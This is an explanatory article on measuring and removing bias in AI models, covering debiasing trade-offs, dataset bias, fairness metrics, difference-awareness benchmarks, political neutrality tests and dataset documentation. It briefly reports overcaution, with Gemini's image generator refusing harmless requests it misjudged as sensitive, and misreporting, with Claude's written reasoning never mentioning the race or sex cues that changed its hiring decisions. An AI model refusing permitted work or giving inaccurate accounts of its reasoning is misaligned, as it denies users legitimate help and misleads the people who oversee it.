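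$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has a combined score of 72. If debiasing lowers the SS to 55 but also damages the model's language ability, reducing its LMS to 80, the combined score is still 72.

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 33 of 160 interventions (20.6%). The scores for the other three kinds of bias worsened significantly in about 151 of 480 evaluations (31.5%). Interventions against profession bias lowered the profession score itself by an average of 3.16 points. Interventions against racial bias lowered the race score by 1.70 points and the profession score by 3.20.

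The methods look better if any fall in the stereotype score for the targeted bias counts as a success:

| Method | What it changes | Runs in which the stereotype score fell |
|---|---|---|
| BiasEdit | Some of the model's parameters | 72.5% |
| Prompt debiasing | The prompt, by adding an instruction and examples | 45% |
| Activation patching | Activations in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Logit steering | Activations in the second-to-last layer | 35% |

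This test is much looser than the one behind the 20.6%, because any fall counts, regardless of its size or what happens to the model's language. BiasEdit also learned from StereoSet items, which may have given it an advantage. Its results varied far more than those of the other methods.

Chand and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in StereoSet. It reflects the stereotypes of modern English-speaking societies, and critics have complained about its spelling and grammar and doubted that all of its "stereotypes" are harmful. The version they used also had 976 items on race but only 78 on religion, so a single changed answer moves a religion score by more than a point. This may partly explain why religion showed the largest side effects, good and bad.

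Chand and colleagues' results show that a developer who measures only the targeted bias can easily miss other biases getting worse. But their conclusion that "every debiasing intervention comes with trade-offs" goes further than their data, because in some runs stereotyping decreased for both the targeted bias and other biases.

More training can have the same effect as editing. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to avoid gender bias. They used direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. Their questions came from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark in which half the questions do not give enough information to answer. A typical question of this kind mentions a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which is good at the job, and the correct choice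 is "not answerable".

Overall accuracy rose for every sensitive attribute in all three models, even though the training covered only gender. But on the unanswerable questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell significantly in all three. Llama 3.1 8B also got worse on the unanswerable questions about sexual orientation and disability. Large gains on the answerable questions hid these losses in the totals. The losses may not all reflect prejudice, since a model that wrongly picks a person could pick the one who doesn't fit the stereotype. Some of the gains are doubtful too, because part of Mistral 7B's improvement came from learning to answer in the required format, which it had often failed to do before the training.

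Both experiments used small models. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) includes one with 70 billion parameters and also reports how much debiasing slows a model's responses. Its two "revise" procedures roughly doubled the time per input, from 7.2 to about 14.6 seconds for the largest model.

### Passing the test

Large commercial models do well on many bias benchmarks. GPT-4, for example, correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of BBQ's unanswerable questions. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and seven other models less directly. Developers had trained all eight on human feedback, partly to stop them from producing offensive text.

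Their main test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with social groups. A model gets a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and has to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of home words paired with Julia, plus the share of office words paired with Ben, minus 1. Zero means no association, and 1 means every word went to the stereotypical name. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), gives the example of a model that pairs three of seven wedding words with Julia and six of seven office words with Ben, for a score of 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29.

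Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested. In one response, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". The models with more parameters tended to be more biased on this test.

In a second test, which measured bias in decisions, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a couple called Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people. It was also more likely to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and white candidates for executive ones. These biases were weaker than those in the word-association test, and the models refused to answer about 20% of the time, whereas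 they never refused in the word test.

The word test probably overstates racial bias in some cases. "Black" and "white" have meanings unrelated to race, as in "a black mood", and the associations were weaker when the test used African or Arab names and absent when it used Asian or Hispanic names. The decision test is more convincing because it resembles something a user might ask, though Bai and colleagues deliberately chose decisions that would not look sensitive. Training on human feedback seems to have changed how these models answer questions that are recognisably about prejudice, but stereotypes still influenced other answers.

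The eight models date from 2023 and early 2024, when few models reasoned at length before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the word test with such reasoning and reports a selective reduction in implicit bias.

### Bigger image collections

Developers can also try to reduce dataset bias by collecting more varied data. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros proposed an experiment, "Name That Dataset", that can show whether this has worked. They trained a classifier to identify which dataset a photograph came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the same visual world, the classifier would do no better than chance.

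In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the experiment with YFCC, CC and DataComp, three large, supposedly diverse modern datasets. Their classifier identified the source of 84.7% of images it had not seen in training, whereas guessing would be right a third of the time.

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) traces some of the differences to how people built the collections. YFCC comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr and contains many images of outdoor scenes and of people interacting. CC and DataComp come from web pages in general, so they contain more advertisements and infographics. DataComp's builders also favoured pictures resembling those in ImageNet, an older dataset, which may be why DataComp's images contain the fewest distinct objects.

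A classifier can use differences that don't matter to anyone training a model, so its 84.7% accuracy doesn't measure harm. But three collections that differ this much can't all match the same population. Adding more Flickr photographs to YFCC would reduce random error, but it wouldn't make Flickr's users more typical.

A developer who knows which skew matters can try to correct it directly. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the language-model method of that name, uses a model to list the attributes visible in each training image, then finds the attribute most informative about each class. If most of the "young" faces in a dataset are women's, an image-editing model turns some of them into young men, and the developer adds the new images to the training data. Seo and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, even when every original image in a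 class had the unwanted attribute.

However, the four benchmark datasets each had a known bias. The statistical test cannot distinguish a misleading attribute from a useful one, so someone still has to decide what the classifier should rely on. In a collection of animal photographs, for example, the test might well flag stripes as the "bias" in pictures of zebras.

### Equality by making people worse off

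Developers can remove a bias, as measured by a fairness metric, without helping anyone. Suppose a screening program detects 90% of cancers in one group of patients and 70% in another. A developer who aims only to equalize these rates can do so by making the program worse for the first group until it detects 70% there too. If each group has 100 people with cancer, the program would then miss 20 more of them in the first group and find no more in the second.

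Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell call this "levelling down". They argue that it is a common result of enforcing fairness metrics, because most of the metrics measure only the gap between groups. Making a model less accurate for one group is usually easier than making it more accurate for another, so an algorithm that has to close the gap will usually do it that way. They propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead. In the example, a rule that the program must detect at least 85% of cancers in each group would force the developer to improve detection in the second group and give no reason to harm the first.

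If the developer raises the lower rate by making the program flag more people in the second group, more healthy people in that group will have unnecessary tests. Collecting better data about the group may avoid this, as it did for the engineer in Suresh and Guttag's example, who added photographs of women to her smile detector's training data.

Levelling down isn't always wrong. In Baumann's simulation, bank clerks ignored men's late payments, so men got loans based on records that made them look more reliable than they were. Removing that advantage makes some men worse off, but they weren't entitled to it. Detecting someone's cancer is different because it takes nothing away from anyone else.

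### Where removal worked

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. At the hospital studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. Black patients at that threshold had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

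The cause was that the developers wanted to find people who needed care but trained the program to predict how much each person would cost. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill. A simple comparison of costs would not have revealed the problem, because the Black patients in the study cost slightly more on average, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for white patients. But they also had far more active illnesses, an average of 1.9 compared with 1.2.

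Checking the program's errors wouldn't have revealed the bias either, because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, classifiers predicted costs equally well for both groups. Prejudiced gold labels present the same difficulty. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias only because they also had diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs.

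The remedy was to predict something closer to medical need. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that this change improves both accuracy and equity. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The new target may also have some bias, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. But it is much closer to the program's purpose, and using it did not require making predictions worse for white patients.

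In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models that screen job applicants. They gave models the same résumé under names suggesting different races or sexes and compared how often each version got an interview. When the prompt was simple, an instruction not to discriminate almost eliminated the gap. The instruction stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. One model's racial gap, averaged over four versions of the instruction, rose from 2% to 11%. Gaps reached 15% with some combinations of model, instruction and added details.

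All the gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Bai and colleagues found the reverse when GPT-4 matched candidates to high- and low-status jobs. The models and tasks differed, but the contrast shows that it is risky to correct a model by pushing it towards the group one expects it to disfavour.

Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

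They then edited the activations of four models whose internals are public. They found a direction for race and one for gender by subtracting the average activation for texts about one group from the average for texts about the other. Unlike Bolukbasi and colleagues, they did not reduce the component along each direction to zero. They moved it to the midpoint between the two groups:

$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\,(v \cdot u_d - b_d)\,u_d$$

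Here *v* is an activation, *u* is the direction for attribute *d* (race or gender), and *b* is the midpoint. If one group's activations average 2 along the race direction and the other's average 4, the edit sets everyone's value along that direction to 3. The edit works whichever group the model favours.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1% in most tests and below 2.5% in all of them. It also worked on résumés without names, where the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Unawareness would fail here, but the edit acts on what the model has inferred from such clues. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by less than half a point for two of the models, 1.1 points for a third and 3.7 points for the smallest.

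Chand and colleagues got much worse results from a closely related technique, perhaps partly for technical reasons. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and used larger models, with 12 to 27 billion parameters. They also found that setting the component to zero, as Chand and colleagues did, could leave one family of models unable to give valid answers.

The tasks also differed. A model can screen résumés without using race, but it needs some concept of race to judge the sentences about race in StereoSet. Karvonen and Marks did not check whether their edit affected bias over age or disability, so side effects like those Chand and colleagues found are still possible. Their prompts also typically lacked the detailed job description that a real employer would include.

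In the health and hiring cases, researchers knew what an unbiased result would look like and could check for it without relying on the biased data or the model's own explanations. Equally sick patients should get the same score, and identical résumés should get the same decision. The researchers also measured bias in the decision that affects people. An embedding has no single decision to check, and how close "nurse" should be to "nanny" depends on what the embedding will be used for. When Bolukbasi and colleagues drew up their list of gendered words, they called the choice subjective and said that developers should ideally adapt it to each application.

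## When is removing bias undesirable?

Debiasing usually makes a model treat groups more alike, which is a mistake when the groups differ in a way that matters to the task. For example, if someone asks a chatbot who is subject to the US draft, an answer that treats men and women alike is wrong, because the draft applies only to men. Other cases are harder because developers often don't know whether a difference in their data is real, and people who agree that it is real may disagree about whether a model should act on it.

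### Gemini's diverse soldiers

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that used the Imagen 2 model to generate pictures of people. It suspended the feature about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to avoid known problems, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures, and to show a range of people. Gemini has users all over the world, so Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, reasoned that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity.

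Google's tuning of Gemini's image generator did not account for requests where showing a range of people is clearly inappropriate. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests that it wrongly classified as sensitive. Raghavan's post does not describe the offending images, but MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) mentions racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white versions of the US Founding Fathers.

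Varying ethnicity was reasonable for the dog walker and improved the picture. That request doesn't specify ethnicity, so the model has to choose one, and always choosing the most common one in its training pictures would also be a bias. But a request for German soldiers in 1943 implies their ethnicity, given what historians know about that army, so the same adjustment made that picture false.

### Two assumptions about data

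Anyone can look up what the Founding Fathers looked like, but a college that wants to admit applicants with "grit" (passion and perseverance towards a goal) has to rely on something like a questionnaire to measure it. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, call the qualities that a decision should depend on the construct space, and the available measurements the observed space. Nobody can see the construct space, so a developer has to make assumptions about it.

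The two outlooks that Baumann borrowed are assumptions of this kind, and Friedler and colleagues define them mathematically. "What you see is what you get" allows only a small error ε in the measured differences between people. For any two people *p* and *q*,

$$|d_{\text{construct}}(p,q) - d_{\text{observed}}(p,q)| \le \varepsilon$$

where *d* is how far apart the two are. "We're all equal" says nothing about the measurements, only that the groups have almost the same spread of abilities in the construct space.

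Suppose group A averages 60 on an admissions test and group B averages 50, and the college adds ten points to every score in group B. Ann, from group A, scored 62. Bea, from group B, scored 55 and now has 65. If the test understates group B's ability by ten points, Bea is more able than Ann and the adjustment ranks them correctly. If the test is accurate, Ann is more able and the adjustment wrongly ranks Bea first. The college cannot tell from the scores alone which is the case.

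Friedler and colleagues proved a result for each assumption. If what you see is what you get, a method that gives similar scores to people with similar records will be fair to individuals. If the groups are equal, a method that equalises decisions across groups will not discriminate between them. But if a developer equalises decisions for groups that really differ, the method discriminates against the group that performs better. (Even under the first assumption, a yes-or-no decision can't be perfectly fair to individuals, since two nearly identical applicants may fall on either side of the cutoff.)

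*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that this disagreement, often described as a conflict between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups, is really about the underlying assumptions. The example of Ann and Bea supports this, since someone who thinks the test is skewed can defend the extra ten points as fairness to Bea as an individual.

Evidence sometimes favours one assumption over another. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African American test-takers, so the scores may not accurately measure their ability.

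Both assumptions are extremes, and the truth may lie between them. If four points of the ten-point gap arise because the test understates group B's ability, and the other six reflect a real difference, the college should add four points to group B's scores. Friedler and colleagues allow for such mixtures in their definitions, but they note that in practice, people who distrust the measurements tend to assume the groups are fully equal because they have no better information.

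"We're all equal" can also be a moral claim that the college should disregard differences caused by things applicants can't control, such as poor local schools. In that case, evidence that the test is accurate doesn't count against the adjustment. Bea's 65 is ten points too high if it represents what she has learned, but it may be about right if it represents what she could have learned at a better school.

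### Benchmarks that reward treating everyone alike

Language models also make mistakes like Gemini's in text. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, report that Claude described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women, and that Gemini recommended the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. They define "difference awareness" as a model's ability to treat groups differently where it should.

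Few tests reward this ability. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. A model could get a perfect score on such a benchmark by ignoring group membership.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the 37 benchmarks by what they test. Descriptive benchmarks test knowledge of facts, and normative benchmarks test value judgments, such as who should get a loan. Correlation benchmarks measure associations without settling whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it should be. For example, one compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". More than half of the 37 were correlation benchmarks, which Wang and colleagues left out of their own tests because the right answer is unclear. Associating women with shopping may be harmful, but a model that hasn't learned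 the association can't recognise the stereotype.

Their own suite has eight benchmarks, each with 2,000 questions:

| Type | Subject | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Religion | Which of two countries had a higher share of a religion's followers |
| Descriptive | Occupation | Which group is overrepresented in a job |
| Descriptive | US law | When an employer or other body may treat groups differently |
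| Descriptive | Asylum | Which religious group could more reasonably claim persecution |
| Normative | Assumptions | Which of two assumptions about people is more harmful |
| Normative | Phrases | Which of two phrases is more harmful |
| Normative | Affirmative action | Whether a group needs extra help to enter a job |
| Normative | Cultural appropriation | Who should avoid a certain costume or activity |

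The correct answer singles out one group in half the questions and treats both groups alike in the other half. One legal question is about a clothing store that bans headwear for its staff. It asks which the store could refuse to let an interviewee wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the baseball cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religious practice.

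Wang and colleagues compute two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions for which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness falls when the model also singles out groups that it should treat alike:

$$\text{contextual awareness} = \frac{\text{groups correctly singled out}}{\text{groups correctly singled out} + \text{groups singled out when both should be treated alike}}$$

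A model that gets 600 of the first 1,000 questions right and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the others scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. Random guessing would score a third on both.

Of the ten models tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on two popular fairness benchmarks, scoring between 0.95 and 1, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. Models with better general knowledge had greater contextual awareness but not greater difference awareness.

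Wang and colleagues then gave three of the larger models four debiasing prompts from earlier research, including one that said it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Models that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. The exception was the asylum benchmark, perhaps because a model prompted to be less biased tends to grant one group's claim rather than deny both. Prompts that encouraged more difference awareness led models to single out groups where they shouldn't.

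The factual errors are the strongest evidence that debiasing can backfire, because a false answer about employment figures is false under any view of fairness. The normative results need more caution. On the affirmative action benchmark, the correct answer is often that Black Americans should get extra help to enter an occupation. Many people would choose "no additional effort", and a model that gives this answer loses points over a political disagreement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that others may hold different values, and advise users to pick the benchmarks that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight. At least four of the eight also depend on US law or circumstances.

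### Lacking the awareness, or not using it

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the low scores. To answer one of these questions, a model has to work out both whether a group difference is relevant and what follows from it. They suggest that models asked to do both at once fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same, a kind of shortcut psychologists call heuristic substitution.

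Their remedy has the model classify each question before answering it. The prompt gives two principles from the philosopher John Rawls. The liberty principle gives everyone equal basic rights, and the difference principle permits inequalities that most benefit the least advantaged. The model replies with one word, "liberty" if group membership is irrelevant to the question or "difference" if it matters. It then answers the question with that label still in its context.

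Zhang and colleagues tested the two-stage method on Wang and colleagues' four normative benchmarks with ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Luna. It had the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 pairings of model and benchmark. The strongest alternative was a prompt containing two solved examples from the same benchmark, which is a considerable advantage. In 38 of the 40 pairings, the two-stage method beat the other three approaches: asking directly, asking the model to reconsider, and giving it Rawls's principles without the first step. Asking models to reconsider often made them worse, as Wang and colleagues had also found. GPT-5.6 Luna's score on affirmative action, averaged over three versions of the request, fell from 77% to 25%.

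However, difference awareness counts only the questions where groups should get different answers. The results look less impressive when the other half are included. These are averages over the ten models:

| Benchmark | Difference awareness, asked directly | Difference awareness, two stages | Accuracy on all questions, asked directly | Accuracy on all questions, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
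| Assumptions | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Phrases | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

On affirmative action, the models gained on one half of the questions and lost about as much on the other half. Qwen2.5-14B, an extreme case, rose from 51% to 87% in difference awareness, but its accuracy on questions where both groups should be treated alike fell from 78% to 13%. In the first stage, it and four other models had labelled every question "difference".

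When Zhang and colleagues also replaced the models' labels with the correct ones, average accuracy on affirmative action rose to 77%. Much of the models' difficulty there was therefore in judging when a difference matters, which is a large part of what most people would mean by awareness. On the two benchmarks about harm, correct and incorrect labels led to similar answers, so the models probably did not improve there by first deciding whether groups differ.

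There is better evidence that equal treatment is a default. In seven models with public internals, Zhang and colleagues found the neurons that responded most when they switched the label from one principle to the other. Turning off the neurons tied to equal treatment lowered accuracy on equal-treatment questions by an average of 20 percentage points, while turning off the same number at random lowered it by 0.4 points. When the models answered normally, six of the seven had more activity in the equal-treatment neurons than in the others for over 70% of questions. So the models seem to lean towards equal treatment. A prompt can change that, but it often makes them lean too far the other way.

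### Accurate about a group, wrong about a person

Treating groups differently in the wrong situation can do serious harm. Wang and colleagues warn that it is unfair discrimination, and that it presents the differences between groups as fixed and legitimate. A developer who defends a model's output as "reflecting reality" may be making this mistake.

A correct statistic about a group can be a poor basis for judging one of its members. Suppose that 60% of the men and 40% of the women who apply for a warehouse job can lift the required weight. A model that uses only sex would reject every woman, including the 40% who can do the job, and accept every man, including the 40% who can't. It would be right 60% of the time, but a lifting test would be far more accurate and would judge each applicant on their merits. If the employer uses the model, its future records will contain no women who succeeded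 in the job, and a model trained on those records will have even less basis for selecting women.

Models can also exaggerate real disparities. If 5% of chief executives are women, an image generator that always draws the most likely gender will produce 100 men in 100 pictures, which is less accurate than a set with five women.

A model should not always ignore groups when it judges individuals. In Baumann's simulated college, the classifier needed to know each applicant's group to interpret a skewed test. Wang and colleagues cite a medical parallel from Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, who found that models that ignore race can be worse at correcting for racial disparities than models that use it. In both cases, the group helps to interpret evidence about a person, whereas the warehouse model uses the group in place of such evidence.

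Sometimes a request gives no evidence about a person's gender. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and a translation program that picks the more likely pronoun will be wrong about many doctors. Google Translate offers both translations. That isn't always possible, since a story needs one protagonist and an image search for nurses has to show some mix of people.

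### Political neutrality

Often no statistic or law can show which political opinion is right, so developers tend to aim for neutrality, and some governments have begun to ask for it. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no model can fully achieve it.

Their arguments are partly philosophical and partly technical. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. A moderate position is still a position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. It is also hard to know whether someone has been neutral, because nobody can foresee all the effects of an answer or be sure of the intentions behind it. On the technical side, training data and the people who rate a model's answers have political leanings. Language models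 also generate text partly at random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer.

Neutrality respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, and it makes sense where reasonable people disagree. But it may not always be desirable. Many users prefer a model that expresses opinions, especially opinions they share. And where one side's claims are less reliable, giving both sides equal space may mean repeating misinformation.

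The philosophical arguments show that no answer will seem neutral from every standpoint, but people can still check whether a model helps one party's supporters more than another's. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality comes in degrees and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer (the output level), three to a model's behaviour as a whole (the system level), and one to all the models that people can choose from (the ecosystem level).

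| Level | Approximation | What the model or developer does | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | Declines to answer | Withholds information that people may need |
| Output | Avoidance | Gives related facts without answering | Can confuse users, and the choice of facts may hint at an answer |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | Presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and answers get long |
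| Output | Output transparency | Gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted | The answer may still mislead or persuade |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Treats all users and comparable topics alike | Rules out personal advice |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Matches each user's own leanings | Reinforces what people already believe |
| System | System transparency | Discloses the model's general slant | Users can be swayed even when they know about it |
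| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Developers offer models with many different slants | Users may get contradictory answers, and some models may spread misinformation |

Some kinds of neutrality are incompatible. If a conservative and a liberal ask the same question, uniform neutrality requires similar answers and reflective neutrality requires different ones. The right choice also depends on the question. Someone who asks where to vote needs a direct answer, while someone who asks about abortion may benefit more from a range of views.

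Fisher and colleagues tested how four models chose among the output-level approaches, using GPT-4o to classify the answers. Its labels matched those of human annotators 75% of the time. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of the questions that asked for a political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on about 21%. On questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Fisher and colleagues thought deserved a direct answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave multiple viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. This is a good example of excessive neutrality if one agrees that the declaration should be beyond dispute.

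### How companies measure political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with the goal that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The company wrote roughly 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The model GPT-5 thinking then graded models' answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing to answer without good reason.

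Two of these faults resemble approximations of neutrality that Fisher and colleagues recommend for some situations. Refusal is both a fault here and one of their recommended approximations, and a model that practised reflective neutrality could easily lose points for amplifying its users' views. A model's score therefore depends partly on which kind of neutrality the tester prefers.

The worst bias scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged questions with a liberal slant produced the most bias. Even the model answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, which fits Fisher and colleagues' view that perfect neutrality cannot be achieved.

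The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, for example, up to 10% of those could be biased under this estimate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a different test that compares a model's answers to opposite requests. A model might have to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and then for the Republicans'. If it writes three detailed paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other, it scores low on even-handedness. Anthropic used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

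Anthropic ran its own models with standing instructions that included a request for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no such instructions, so small differences in the ranking don't mean much. Using a Claude model as the grader seems less of a problem, since GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness verdicts 92% of the time. The two graders disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

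All of these models now have successors. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 performed similarly to its earlier models on tests of bias and integrity, which include political even-handedness.

High scores do not guarantee that users will see a model as neutral. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models. These perceptions may be wrong, but a model could also write equally good essays for both parties and still show a preference when asked an open question.

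Anthropic's test also has the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in fairness benchmarks. It rewards equal treatment whether or not the two sides are equal. Some prompts are questions about what research supports a position, and the grader checks whether the evidence in both answers is similarly strong. Where most of the research supports one side, an accurate model would have to give a weaker answer for the other and could lose points for it.

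## What does documenting a dataset's bias achieve?

Whether a bias matters depends on how someone uses the data, which a dataset's builders often can't predict. A news archive in which most chief executives are men may suit a study of journalism but be a poor basis for ranking job applicants. If removing the skew would spoil the archive for that study, its builders can leave it in and document it, so that anyone screening applicants knows to use other data.

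*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that machine learning had no standard way to document datasets, and borrowed one from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet listing its test results and recommended uses. All capacitors (parts that store electric charge) depart a little from the ideal, and a flaw that ruins one circuit may make no difference in another. The manufacturer doesn't know which circuit a customer is building, so it publishes the measurements.

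### How a description could change a decision

A datasheet answers more than 50 questions about why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and how others should use it. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data. Someone who has to explain in writing how they chose their sample may notice a problem with it in time to choose a better sample. Gebru and colleagues therefore oppose generating datasheets automatically, even though it would be quicker.

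Gebru and colleagues spent about a year refining the questions, partly with product teams at two large US technology companies. Teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. They also reworded the questions to discourage bare yes-or-no answers.

The main benefit of documentation for people choosing a dataset is information they can't get from the data itself. The bank in Baumann's simulation, for example, could not tell from its repayment records whether women were less able to repay or clerks were lenient with men. If a datasheet recorded that clerks decided for themselves which payments to mark as late, the bank would know to check those decisions first.

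An accurate datasheet helps only if the reader recognizes the problem in the data it describes. The developers of the health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied knew that it predicted costs. A datasheet giving the label as "annual cost" would have been correct, but someone would still have had to ask whether cost is a fair stand-in for medical need. Gebru and colleagues don't intend datasheets to prove that a dataset measures what it is supposed to measure, though a datasheet may contain enough detail to show that it doesn't.

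### Datasheets, data statements and cards

Researchers have proposed several formats, which differ mainly in what they describe and how much they demand of the writer:

| Format | Proposed by | What it describes | A question it should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Gebru and colleagues | Any dataset | If the data is a sample, does it represent the larger set, and how did the creators check? |
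| Data statement | Emily Bender and Batya Friedman | Language data | What are the native languages and social backgrounds of the people who labelled the text? |
| Model card | Margaret Mitchell and colleagues | A trained model | What is the model for, and what are its known limitations? |
| Data Card | Google | A dataset, in a shorter form than a datasheet | Which uses does a fairness analysis show to be unsuitable? |

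Bender and Friedman's format would be the most useful for tracing dialect bias in the comment classifier, since a general description of a dataset can easily leave out how its annotators speak. A datasheet can help explain why a classifier flags too many comments in one dialect, but only tests of the finished classifier can show how many, and those results belong in a model card.

Google Research's *Offer Explanations of Fairness*, a guide to writing Data Cards, comes closest to treating bias as something to manage. It says that developers can't mitigate some biases and that others are desirable because they reflect how people really behave. It advises dataset builders to disclose a bias even when they can't offer a workaround. It gives as a good example the card for the More Inclusive Annotated People dataset, which discusses the difference between the gender a person appears to have and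 the gender they identify with.

### An entry for the comment classifier

Suppose the developer of the comment classifier collected 20,000 tweets by searching for hostile words, then hired annotators through an outside company. A short entry for this invented dataset might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you create it? | To train a classifier that picks out comments for human moderators to check |
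| Is it a representative sample? | No. We searched for 17 hostile terms, and 30% of the tweets have the label "abusive", a far higher share than on Twitter as a whole |
| How did you label it? | Three annotators judged each tweet and we took the majority vote. We kept the individual votes |
| What were the instructions? | Mark any tweet containing a slur as abusive. Annotators could not see who was talking to whom |
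| Who were the annotators? | Forty contractors. The vendor did not tell us their pay, dialects or locations |
| What biases do you know of? | The labels probably overstate abuse in African American English. Very few tweets show abuse of disabled people |
| What should nobody use it for? | Deleting comments automatically, or estimating how common abuse is |

A reader could act on several of these answers. A forum with many African American members could pay people who know the dialect to relabel the tweets that contain slurs. Abuse is much rarer on Twitter than in this dataset, so a developer can expect a larger share of a classifier's flags to be wrong in real use than in testing.

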